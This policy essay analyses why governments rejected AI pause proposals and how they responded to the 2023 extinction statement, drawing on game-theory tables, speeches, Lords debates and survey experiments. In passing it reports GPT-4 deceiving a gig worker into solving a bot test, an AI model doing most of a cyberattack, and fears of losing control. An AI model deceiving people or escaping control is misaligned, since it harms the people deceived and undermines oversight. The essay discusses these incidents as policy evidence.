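If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −6 by pausing. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 from a joint pause. This is the situation Rounds described. The payoffs in the table are based on the assumptions that a lead is valuable, that falling behind is disastrous, that a race does little damage in itself, and that neither country can see what the other is doing in time to respond.

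Now suppose a race is much more dangerous, perhaps because both countries skip safety work to stay level. Only the bottom right cell changes:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −6, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −6 | −5, −5 |

Without inspection, racing is still the better choice, because −5 beats −6. Danger alone does not rescue the pause.

Inspection can make a pause hold. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance of catching a secret training run early enough for the other country to start racing before it falls behind. A country that cheats then has a 60% chance of getting ahead and a 40% chance of setting off a race. With the first table's numbers, cheating is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, more than the 3 from keeping the agreement, so the pause collapses. With the second table's numbers, cheating is worth only 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, less than the 3 from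 keeping the agreement, so neither country gains by breaking the pause.

Better inspection would also stabilise the pause in the first table, but only if inspectors caught more than half of all cheats. In the second table, catching more than one in five would be enough, because verification can be less reliable when a race is more dangerous.

The second table applies only if both governments believe in the danger, value the outcomes alike, cannot be overtaken by a third country and have already agreed to pause. If each expects the other to race from the start, both will race even if the other conditions hold.

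### Kendall and PauseAI

British ministers avoided giving a view on a pause in 2023, but the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, gave one three years later. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at a London defence think tank on 28 April, Kendall (2026) said that pausing AI would be "a double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests. She said it would mean "leaving this powerful technology to be exploited by other nations" and would put an "out of office" sign on the country's front door. Her department said in a press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, that she had "rejected calls to pause".

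This is a strong argument against Britain stopping alone. Britain has talented researchers but does not control most of the world's leading laboratories, so if it stopped, it would lose influence and most of the danger would remain.

The campaign group PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, where its British director, Joseph Miller, said that no serious advocate wanted Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally. The group instead wants an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems. It expects Britain to lead the effort to get one because Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023.

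Miller's reply succeeds against the speech as Kendall gave it. Kendall mentioned calls for a pause "including in Parliament", but the main such call that year, in the House of Lords in January, was for an international moratorium, which Britain could propose without stopping work at any laboratory in the meantime. She told her audience that the choice "isn't between a world that has AI and one that does not", which few of her opponents would dispute. She could have argued that an international agreement is unattainable, or that Britain would waste its influence by seeking one, but she did not.

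### The China argument in 2026

President Donald Trump's administration has made the rivalry with China its main reason for refusing to slow down AI development. The immediate cause was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September 2026 in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei thought one company acting alone would not be enough. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. His main competitors, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed him.

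Trump replied the next day, on a trip to Ireland, that "whoever wins AI wins". *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help deal with the risks. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he promised never to "stifle" the technology and said the race would have no "second place", according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes him alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to hold laboratories accountable but also to stay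 ahead.

Trump's position matches the first payoff table, in which a lead is worth almost everything and the race itself is safe. But his claim that the United States is leading "by a lot" sits awkwardly with it, because the larger the lead, the less the country would lose from a short pause. The Future of Life Institute's claim about catching up has also become less convincing. Kendall said in April that open-source models were "rapidly following the frontier", and Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. If the lead is smaller than Trump says, his argument against the United States stopping alone is stronger.

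Events have weakened the premise that China would not even discuss restraint. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for talking about AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up exchange in November. Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

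None of this is a Chinese offer to pause, and a sentence about human control commits Xi to very little. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times were also suspicious of the United States, and thought that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who did not shared the aim of containing China. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their commitment to competing makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump has said he would rather not cooperate, so China is not solely to blame for the current lack of a joint pause.

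### Nobody could verify or enforce it

The argument that a pause could not be verified or enforced is the only one of the five directed specifically at a joint pause. Matheny told Rounds that it would be "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify. Urs Gasser, a professor of technology policy at TUM in Munich, also thought a global moratorium could not be enforced, according to the university's interview with him, *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023).

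The argument rests on two premises, that outsiders cannot see a large training run and that they could not stop one if they did. Matheny's own opening statement undermines both, at least inside the United States. He asked the government to:

- make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models above a certain size
- require cloud providers to check who their customers are before training large models
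- license advanced chips only if someone could throttle them remotely
- fund research into controls built into chips, to block the training of large models without safeguards

With the first two measures, American officials could have verified a pause by American companies, which in 2023 were most of the companies that mattered. Nothing on the list would have let inspectors into Chinese data centres, and Matheny described the built-in controls as a "moonshot". His two positions are therefore consistent, because a worldwide pause was not possible with the tools available in 2023, while a national one depended mostly on political will.

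Since then the case for domestic enforcement has become stronger. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export control law to ban two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Garekar explains that officials feared users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The ban applied to finished models rather than training, but it halted a leading American company's best products under existing law.

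International verification has progressed much less. Computing power has become more concentrated, which should help inspectors. Kendall said five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier. But if developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer chips, training runs will become easier to hide.

In December 2026, Amodei added that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted that such an agreement would hold, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He preferred measures that slow AI without a formal stop, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation (training one model on the output of another).

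### The Lords debate of January 2026

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than the best human minds. The moratorium would apply to systems nobody had yet built, whereas the pause letter's threshold was the best model then on the market. The debate was still the fullest discussion of a joint pause in the British Parliament that year up to Kendall's speech, and Westminster Brief reproduces it at length.

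Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, spoke first, with support from the campaign group ControlAI. He argued that each company was racing because its competitors were, and that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its weapons or infrastructure. He said governments had reached agreements in worse times, citing a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. His argument matches the second payoff table, in which a race is so bad for everyone that an agreement can hold even with imperfect inspection.

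Hunt also reported that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in Davos the week before that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Another peer said the condition was that every other country and company agree. Hassabis gave up nothing by making this promise, since its condition may never be met. The promise still matters because he had not signed the pause letter in 2023, and his laboratory is one of the few that any pause would have to include. It also suggests that he was held back by the behaviour of rivals rather than by doubt about the danger.

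Several peers shared Hunt's fears but did not support his proposed moratorium. After talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium would be "unenforceable". He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on requiring companies by law to open their models for safety testing. Another peer thought that Trump would block any international deal, and the president's remarks in September have so far supported that prediction.

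A third objector compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes enormous facilities that satellites can see, yet North Korea managed it. He argued that superintelligent AI would need less and be easier to hide, so a "one-sided moratorium" might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first. The objection seems not to apply to Hunt's request for an international agreement, but the objector was right to press it, because an agreement that one country secretly ignores is one-sided in practice. His al-Qaeda example is less convincing, because a terrorist group is much more likely to steal a leading model than to gather the chips to train one.

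The minister replied that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that leading in AI was the way to "keep us safest of all". She did not say whether a moratorium was desirable or possible. Paul Scully had deflected in the same way in 2023.

### Faster rules instead of slower development

European commissioners preferred passing the AI Act to pausing, and several advisers in Washington made a similar case. In TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that governments did not need a new system for governing AI and should "upgrade the legislative and regulatory efforts already underway". Gasser listed tools that already existed, including OECD principles linked to more than 400 ways of applying them. He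 wished the famous signatories would put pressure on Congress instead of asking for a pause. At the Senate hearing, Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days".

The institute conceded part of Sankar's point by admitting that its governance measures would take longer than six months. It replied that a pause would complement new rules, because it would "channel the political will" for them and give competing companies time to agree on safety protocols. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA met to write safety rules, after which the research resumed.

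Asilomar is better evidence for a voluntary pause than for a government moratorium, because the scientists chose to halt their own work. The comparison is also imperfect because biologists in the 1970s mostly worked in universities and did not have billions of dollars of investment depending on their next experiment.

Those who preferred rules to a pause assumed that the rules would arrive in time and cover the right models, but in April 2023 the European draft did not cover them. Spies, in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*, pointed out that general-purpose AI fitted none of the draft's risk categories. He also cited a German study in which it was unclear whether 40% of the AI systems examined counted as high-risk. Parliament was working on the problem, but the AI Act was still unfinished when officials offered it as a substitute for a pause.

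The EU adopted its law in 2024, so its officials can claim that the argument held up, at least for Europe. It has held up badly in the United States and Britain, where development sped up without the legislation that was supposed to make a pause unnecessary. By September 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. In Britain, one peer complained in January that ministers had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill.

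Trump's administration has largely stopped arguing, as a critic of the 2023 letter could, that law was a better answer than a pause. At the White House on 29 September, Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. He is offering a voluntary accord instead of a law or a pause.

Hunt reminded the Lords of a case where lawmakers did act early. Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Nobody had to pause anything, because the rule was ready before the technology. This is the best precedent for those who prefer rules to a pause, but to follow it they would have needed to start much earlier.

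### The benefits forgone

Kendall said the countries that harness AI would lead the race to cure diseases, discover new materials and create trillion-dollar companies. Trump calls the technology "bigger than the industrial revolution". In the Lords debate, a peer sceptical of moratoriums pointed to research on proteins, new energy sources and climate change.

Few supporters of slowing down deny AI's benefits. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, wrote that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. People in that position could die before a delayed cure arrives. Amodei still wants a slower pace because he thinks progress would "still seem fast" and the extra time would make the benefits safer to reach.

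The benefits lost to a pause depend first on which systems it stops. The pause letter would have left every existing model running, and PauseAI exempts narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Protein folding is therefore a poor example of a benefit that a pause would block. Lord Tarassenko noted that AlphaFold, the system that solved it, is a narrow AI built for that task, so a pause on the most powerful general models would not have stopped it. Future general models may well make discoveries that narrow ones cannot, but those benefits are uncertain and have not yet been demonstrated.

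The strength of the argument from lost benefits depends as much on a pause's length as on its scope. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. PauseAI wants one that lasts until there is "clear consensus" that developers can build the most powerful systems safely, which could take decades, so the argument is much stronger against its demand than it was against the letter's.

Each month of delay would also now mean giving up more progress than before. Kendall said that the capabilities of AI models now double every four months, where they used to double every eight. On her figures, six months of progress once meant an improvement of about 1.7 times and now means about 2.8 times. Officials can cite that as a measure of what a pause would give up. Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons for slowing down, because safety work has to keep up with it.

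### Speculative dangers and present harms

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told TechTarget in March 2023 that the letter's scenarios were "far removed from the practical realities" of language models. She thought the letter would shift the debate from making AI safe to stopping it. Gasser objected that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any task, drew attention away from the misinformation and bias that ChatGPT was already producing.

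The claim that the large dangers are unreal is separate from the claim that they distract people from present harms. If they are unreal, there is no reason for any kind of pause, but if they are real and also a distraction, the remedy is to deal with both the dangers and the present harms.

The institute answered the distraction charge by calling the two concerns "not mutually exclusive" and listing work it had supported on present harms, including the AI Act. Its answer to the charge of speculation was weaker. It gave three examples of danger: a drug-design model that researchers had used to generate novel biochemical weapons, GPT-4 tricking a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, and a man's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. All three involved existing systems, which a pause on successors to GPT-4 would not have affected, so Omaar had a fair point about the evidence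 in 2023.

She would have more trouble making that argument now, at least about cyberattacks. A peer told the Lords in January 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used an Anthropic model to carry out an attack in which the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. In April the AI Security Institute confirmed that another Anthropic model, Mythos, could find new software vulnerabilities. Mythos also became the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

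The evidence for extinction risk, by contrast, still consists mainly of expert judgement, extrapolation and experiments in which models misbehave. The AI Security Institute warned in December 2025 that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A government can reasonably find this evidence inconclusive, but it is harder to say that only outsiders and campaigners take the danger seriously, since the British government's own experts do.

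Trump goes further and calls the fears "a hoax". On 14 September he told a conference by telephone that robots would not take over the world. He argued mainly from motive, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, who used to run his AI policy, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

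The two explanations conflict because the same rules cannot both bankrupt the companies and entrench them. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, self-interest cannot explain why their leaders want the rules. Neither man's account of motive settles whether the danger is real. Sacks also told companies frightened of their own unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In making this argument against a government moratorium, he conceded that a voluntary pause may be the responsible thing to do.

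## Official answers to the extinction statement

The signatories of the extinction statement asked for nothing specific, so governments had much less to refuse than they had with the pause letter. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels mostly treated the warning with respect, and within five months two leaders had read the whole one-sentence statement aloud in major speeches.

### Four degrees of recognition

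A government recognises a risk when its officials say publicly that the risk exists and deserves attention. This creates no legal duty, but it makes later inaction harder to defend, because opponents can quote the words back. How much harder depends on how far the official went. There are roughly four degrees:

- noting the warning, by acknowledging that experts have issued it
- calling it serious, by saying that the danger is real or needs attention
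- adopting its wording, by repeating the sentence about extinction with approval
- tying money or law to it, by giving the risk as a reason for spending or for a rule

The scale measures what officials said, and they may have believed more or less than that. The top degree also needs some care, because a leader can cite extinction as the reason for a programme the government had already planned for other purposes.

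| Date in 2023 | Who answered | Degree | Stated view of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Karine Jean-Pierre, White House | Noted the warning | None |
| 30 May | Rishi Sunak | Noted the warning and promised to look at it | None |
| 31 May | John Kirby, White House | Called it serious | None |
| 1 June | President Biden | Noted scientists' fears, without mentioning the statement | None |
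| June | Margrethe Vestager, European Commission | Noted the risk | "Quite small" |
| Early July | Brando Benifei, European Parliament | Called the risk real but put everyday effects first | None |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Adopted the wording and tied an existing bill to it | None |
| 26 October | Rishi Sunak | Adopted the wording and tied money to it | Unlikely |

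### The White House

On 30 May, a few hours after the statement came out, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war or a pandemic. According to the White House transcript, she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities. She added that companies had to make sure their products were safe before release, and said she would "let the public read that letter."

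She did not use the word "extinction" or say whether Biden agreed. Her main point was almost the same as a sentence in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) of 4 May, which begins by calling AI "one of the most powerful technologies of our time". White House staff had written that sentence nearly four weeks earlier, before the extinction statement existed, so it was not written as a response to it. She also attributed the statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs", apparently confusing it with the pause letter, which Musk had signed. Her remarks therefore do not show a considered position on the statement.

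The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, the narrower question of whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby said the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office, and that Biden wanted government and companies to work on them together. He ended, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." It is not entirely clear from the White House transcript what he meant by "this", since his previous sentences were about AI in general and he did not say "extinction" either. But his "yes" came in answer to a yes-or-no question about the warning. Two months earlier, the council had not answered Fox News's question about a moratorium.

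Biden himself spoke about AI on 1 June, in a speech to graduating Air Force officers in Colorado. *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (Biden, 2023) lists AI among the technologies that could change the character of war. Biden then said he had met eight leading AI scientists in his office, and that "some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning." Headlines presented this as the president's own warning, but he was reporting other people's worry, and he went straight on to call AI "an incredible opportunity." He used the phrase "existential threat" in the speech for climate change. He didn't mention the extinction statement, and the worry he reported, that AI could overtake human thinking, falls short of the statement's concern that it could cause human extinction.

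The administration's underlying view is clearer in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (4 May 2023), in which an official argued that reducing the harms of current systems would "provide the basis for effective responses" to much more powerful systems later. On this view, a government does not need to decide how likely extinction is, because it would start with the same work either way. This is partly right, since an agency that learns to test current models will be better at testing later ones. But a rule against discriminatory hiring software would do very little about a model that its developers could no longer control.

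None of these replies came with funding or legislation, and a later president could withdraw the recognition with a public statement. By September 2026, Trump was calling the fears "a hoax".

### Sunak in May and October

Sunak shared the statement on Twitter the day it was published and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he also told broadcasters that people would be concerned by talk of an existential risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that he wanted them to be reassured. He said that he had discussed safeguards with company heads the week before and that Britain could play a "leadership role" in regulation.

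A government that says it is looking at something promises attention but gives no conclusion. Still, Sunak spoke of existential risk more readily than anyone at the White House. The statement's organisers had hoped to make the subject respectable, and he did much to help by sharing the statement with his followers and discussing the subject on television as prime minister.

The day after the statement, Hayward (2023) noted in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that ministers were still relying on existing regulators, which critics thought might lack the power to deal with AI's dangers. Sunak was therefore asking the public to be reassured by a system he had not yet strengthened.

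Sunak went much further on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began with dangers already familiar to governments, namely chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the extinction statement in full. He said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that because the consequences would be so serious, and so many of the developers were themselves worried, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

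Quoting a warning of extinction is consistent with calling extinction unlikely, because the signatories gave no probability. They compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments prepare for without expecting them in any given year.

The following spring, the philosopher Huw Price set out the reasoning in full in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, not counting people who would have been born later. Price took commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the tolerable risk from a technology that might wipe out humanity.

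A well-known objection to this reasoning, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution, however far-fetched the story. Price accepted that this is a reasonable worry in general but thought it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such figures are informed guesses, and a sceptic can fairly doubt that anyone knows enough to make them. But to ignore the risk on Price's terms, the sceptic would have to be confident that the true figure is hundreds of thousands of times lower.

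Sunak never said what he meant by "unlikely", which could cover anything from one in ten to one in a million. He did accept Price's principle when it came to studying the risk. His government published an analysis of AI's dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence services, and he announced a safety institute to test new models. He also proposed an international expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments.

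Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly on principle and partly because nobody could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The second reason is a fair argument against detailed rules on how to build a model, but a poor one against requiring companies to let officials test their models, since testing is how officials would come to understand them. Sunak complained that companies were "marking their own homework", yet the access to models he was proud of depended on those companies' goodwill.

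Sunak cited £100 million for a taskforce, which he called more public funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. The taskforce was planned before either open letter appeared, so the extinction statement cannot have prompted it, though it may well have helped turn it towards safety. In the same speech, Sunak promised another £100 million for using AI to find medical treatments and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer.

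Even so, Britain's recognition of the risk has lasted better than America's. The institute Sunak announced, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was still warning about loss of control in December 2025, under a different government. Its staff are paid to keep studying the problem, whether or not a prime minister raises it.

### The Commission and Parliament

Six weeks before Sunak's speech, Ursula von der Leyen read the same sentence to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She introduced it by saying that Europe "should not underestimate the very real threats" of AI. Unlike Sunak, she did not call extinction unlikely or tell anyone not to worry. She said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". Her wording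 was the strongest endorsement of the statement from any of these leaders.

Most of her proposals in response predated the statement or addressed something else. She urged Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, but the Commission had proposed it two years before the statement, and fear of extinction had played no part in its design. She also called for a global panel like the IPCC to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. This proposal was new and followed most naturally from the sentence she had quoted.

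Then she announced that Europe would let start-ups train their own models on its supercomputers. This was an odd promise to make a minute or two after quoting a warning about extinction, and it suggests that she was using the warning to support a broader case for European leadership in AI. The promise was not reckless, since the start-ups were unlikely to build anything more dangerous than the leading American laboratories already had.

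In June, her own vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, had told the BBC that the risk of extinction probably existed, "but I think the likelihood is quite small". She was more worried that AI systems would discriminate against people. The Commission gave two different impressions of the risk within three months, although both women wanted the same law passed as soon as possible.

Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, took a position close to Vestager's. Vanham (2023), writing in Fortune in early July, asked him whether he shared Sam Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei replied that the existential risks "are there" and "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either". He said the law was about AI's effect on everyday life and that people's real problems were "other than eradication of civilization".

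Three weeks earlier, the European Parliament had voted for binding rules on the developers of large models, which neither London nor Washington had done. Politicians could evidently support such rules without worrying much about extinction, while Sunak was worried about extinction but opposed the rules.

### Were governments looking at the wrong danger?

Some people who had advised governments on AI for years thought the statement was distracting ministers. One of them, Neil Lawrence, is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who sat on the government's AI Council and was interim chair of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. On 6 June, Lawrence (2023) wrote to Chloe Smith, the science secretary, that he had become concerned about the direction of the public debate. He asked her to stay focused on work already under way, including the Online Safety Bill, a bill on digital markets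 and a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms. He welcomed debate about improving the March white paper but warned against "being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats".

Lawrence objected to the attention given to extinction. He did not argue that it was impossible, and he did not name the statement. He had helped shape the policy he was defending, so he had unusual knowledge of what ministers might neglect, but also a stake in keeping the policy. The government announced its AI safety summit the next day.

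Other critics said much the same in public. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) argued on the day the statement came out that it distracted from demonstrable problems such as propaganda and bias, and that it suited the companies because it exaggerated the power of their products without limiting what they could do. A Nature editorial that June compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, and claimed that such talk encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation.

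A House of Lords committee reached a more qualified view in early 2024. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee found that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. However, the committee did not rule out catastrophe and noted that there were no good early-warning signs. The essay also objects, as the peers did not, that people in rich countries decide which AI risks count as global priorities while misinformation is already doing damage in countries such as Kenya.

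Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, replied for the statement's organisers that there was no reason why regulators could not also manage what he called the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI. Price agreed, and added that decisions about current systems will limit the choices available later, so the same institutions should deal with both. He also argued, against Nature's editors, that the burden of proof is unequal, because governments that take extinction seriously and are wrong will have wasted some effort, but dismissing a real threat could be fatal.

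Price's point about unequal costs is strong, but it doesn't fully answer Lawrence. Ministers have limited staff and time, and Parliament can pass only so many bills. A government that could in principle handle both kinds of danger might still neglect one in a particular year, though whether that happened is a question of fact.

The objection also depends on the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn draws attention from present harms. Its supporters seldom check these causal links. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment may have caused the fear of extinction rather than the other way round. Even if the talk did attract money, it would not follow that anyone cared less about bias. The paper concedes that technology executives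 who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

### What experiments have found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

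Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read about AI's existential dangers, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while the fourth read nothing. Each reading group saw five headlines with short introductions. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

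The doomsday headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in ratings compared with the group that read nothing, with p-values in brackets. The p-values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 are conventionally treated as significant.

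| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

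Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, is what a critic would have predicted, but it narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, including participants who had read about existential risks, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, such as job losses and misinformation, than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

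These are good experiments, but they measured the public, not ministers. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, while officials had months of summits, briefings and lobbying. A rating scale also lets people score every danger highly, whereas a government has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the Zurich results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms.

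The British case offers only a little evidence about governments. The Online Safety Bill, the first item on Lawrence's list, became law on 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's speech, and the digital markets bill followed in May 2024. The first was well advanced before the extinction statement appeared, and ministers had introduced the second a month before that, so their passage shows only that ministers did not drop work they had already begun. The government had decided against new AI legislation in March 2023, two months before the statement, so the statement did not cause that decision.

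Sunak's argument in October is better evidence for the critics. He argued against legislating yet because future models were poorly understood, and this also left biased or unreliable systems already in use without new rules. British officials understood those systems well enough to regulate them, and EU officials were already trying to do so.

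## Meetings with company heads and voluntary promises

In May and June 2023, American, British and European leaders met the heads of the companies that could have carried out a training pause. Over the next sixteen months, the talks led to several sets of written promises, which committed the companies to less than the announcements sometimes implied.

In a consultation, a government and a company exchange views, and neither has to act afterwards. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government. No law enforces it, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. A binding duty comes from law and applies whether or not the company agrees.

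In 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, claiming that it restricted innovation. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta still had to comply with the AI Act's obligations from 2 August. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show by other means that it met the law's transparency and copyright requirements. None of the promises that companies made in 2023 were backed by a comparable law at the time.

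### The White House, 4 May 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris led the American meeting five weeks after the pause letter became public. Nine other senior officials joined her, including the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the president's chief of staff. The guests were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined briefly and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger", as AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023) reports.

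Reporters could not attend, so the main evidence is the White House readout, the government's own short account of the meeting. It gives three topics:

- the need for companies to be more open about their systems with policymakers and the public
- ways to evaluate and verify that the systems are safe, secure and effective
- protection of the systems from malicious actors and attacks

The readout uses the word "committed" once, to say that the company heads "committed to continue engaging with the Administration". This was a promise to keep talking, so the meeting was a consultation.

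Harris was sterner in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), writing that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to ensure that their products were safe. She added that she and Biden were committed to "advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation", but described none. According to the White House transcript, a reporter had asked a senior official the evening before the meeting whether it was a precursor to a push for legislation. The official replied that Congress needed to hold technology companies accountable but did not announce a bill.

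Another reporter on the same call asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The official did not say yes, but she said the technology would "demand responsible behavior from all parties" and that officials wanted to discuss how the companies would fulfil their existing pledges.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) lists three measures announced the same day. The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new research institutes in areas such as climate, agriculture and cybersecurity. The president's budget office would publish draft rules that summer on how federal agencies use AI. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would let thousands of people probe their models at DEF CON, a large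 hacker convention in August.

Only the DEF CON exercise called for any action by the companies. It was useful in a way a pause would not have been, because it dealt with models people were already using. But when a reporter asked whether it would continue as new models came out or was "a one-shot snapshot", an official called it an important first step and did not promise to repeat it.

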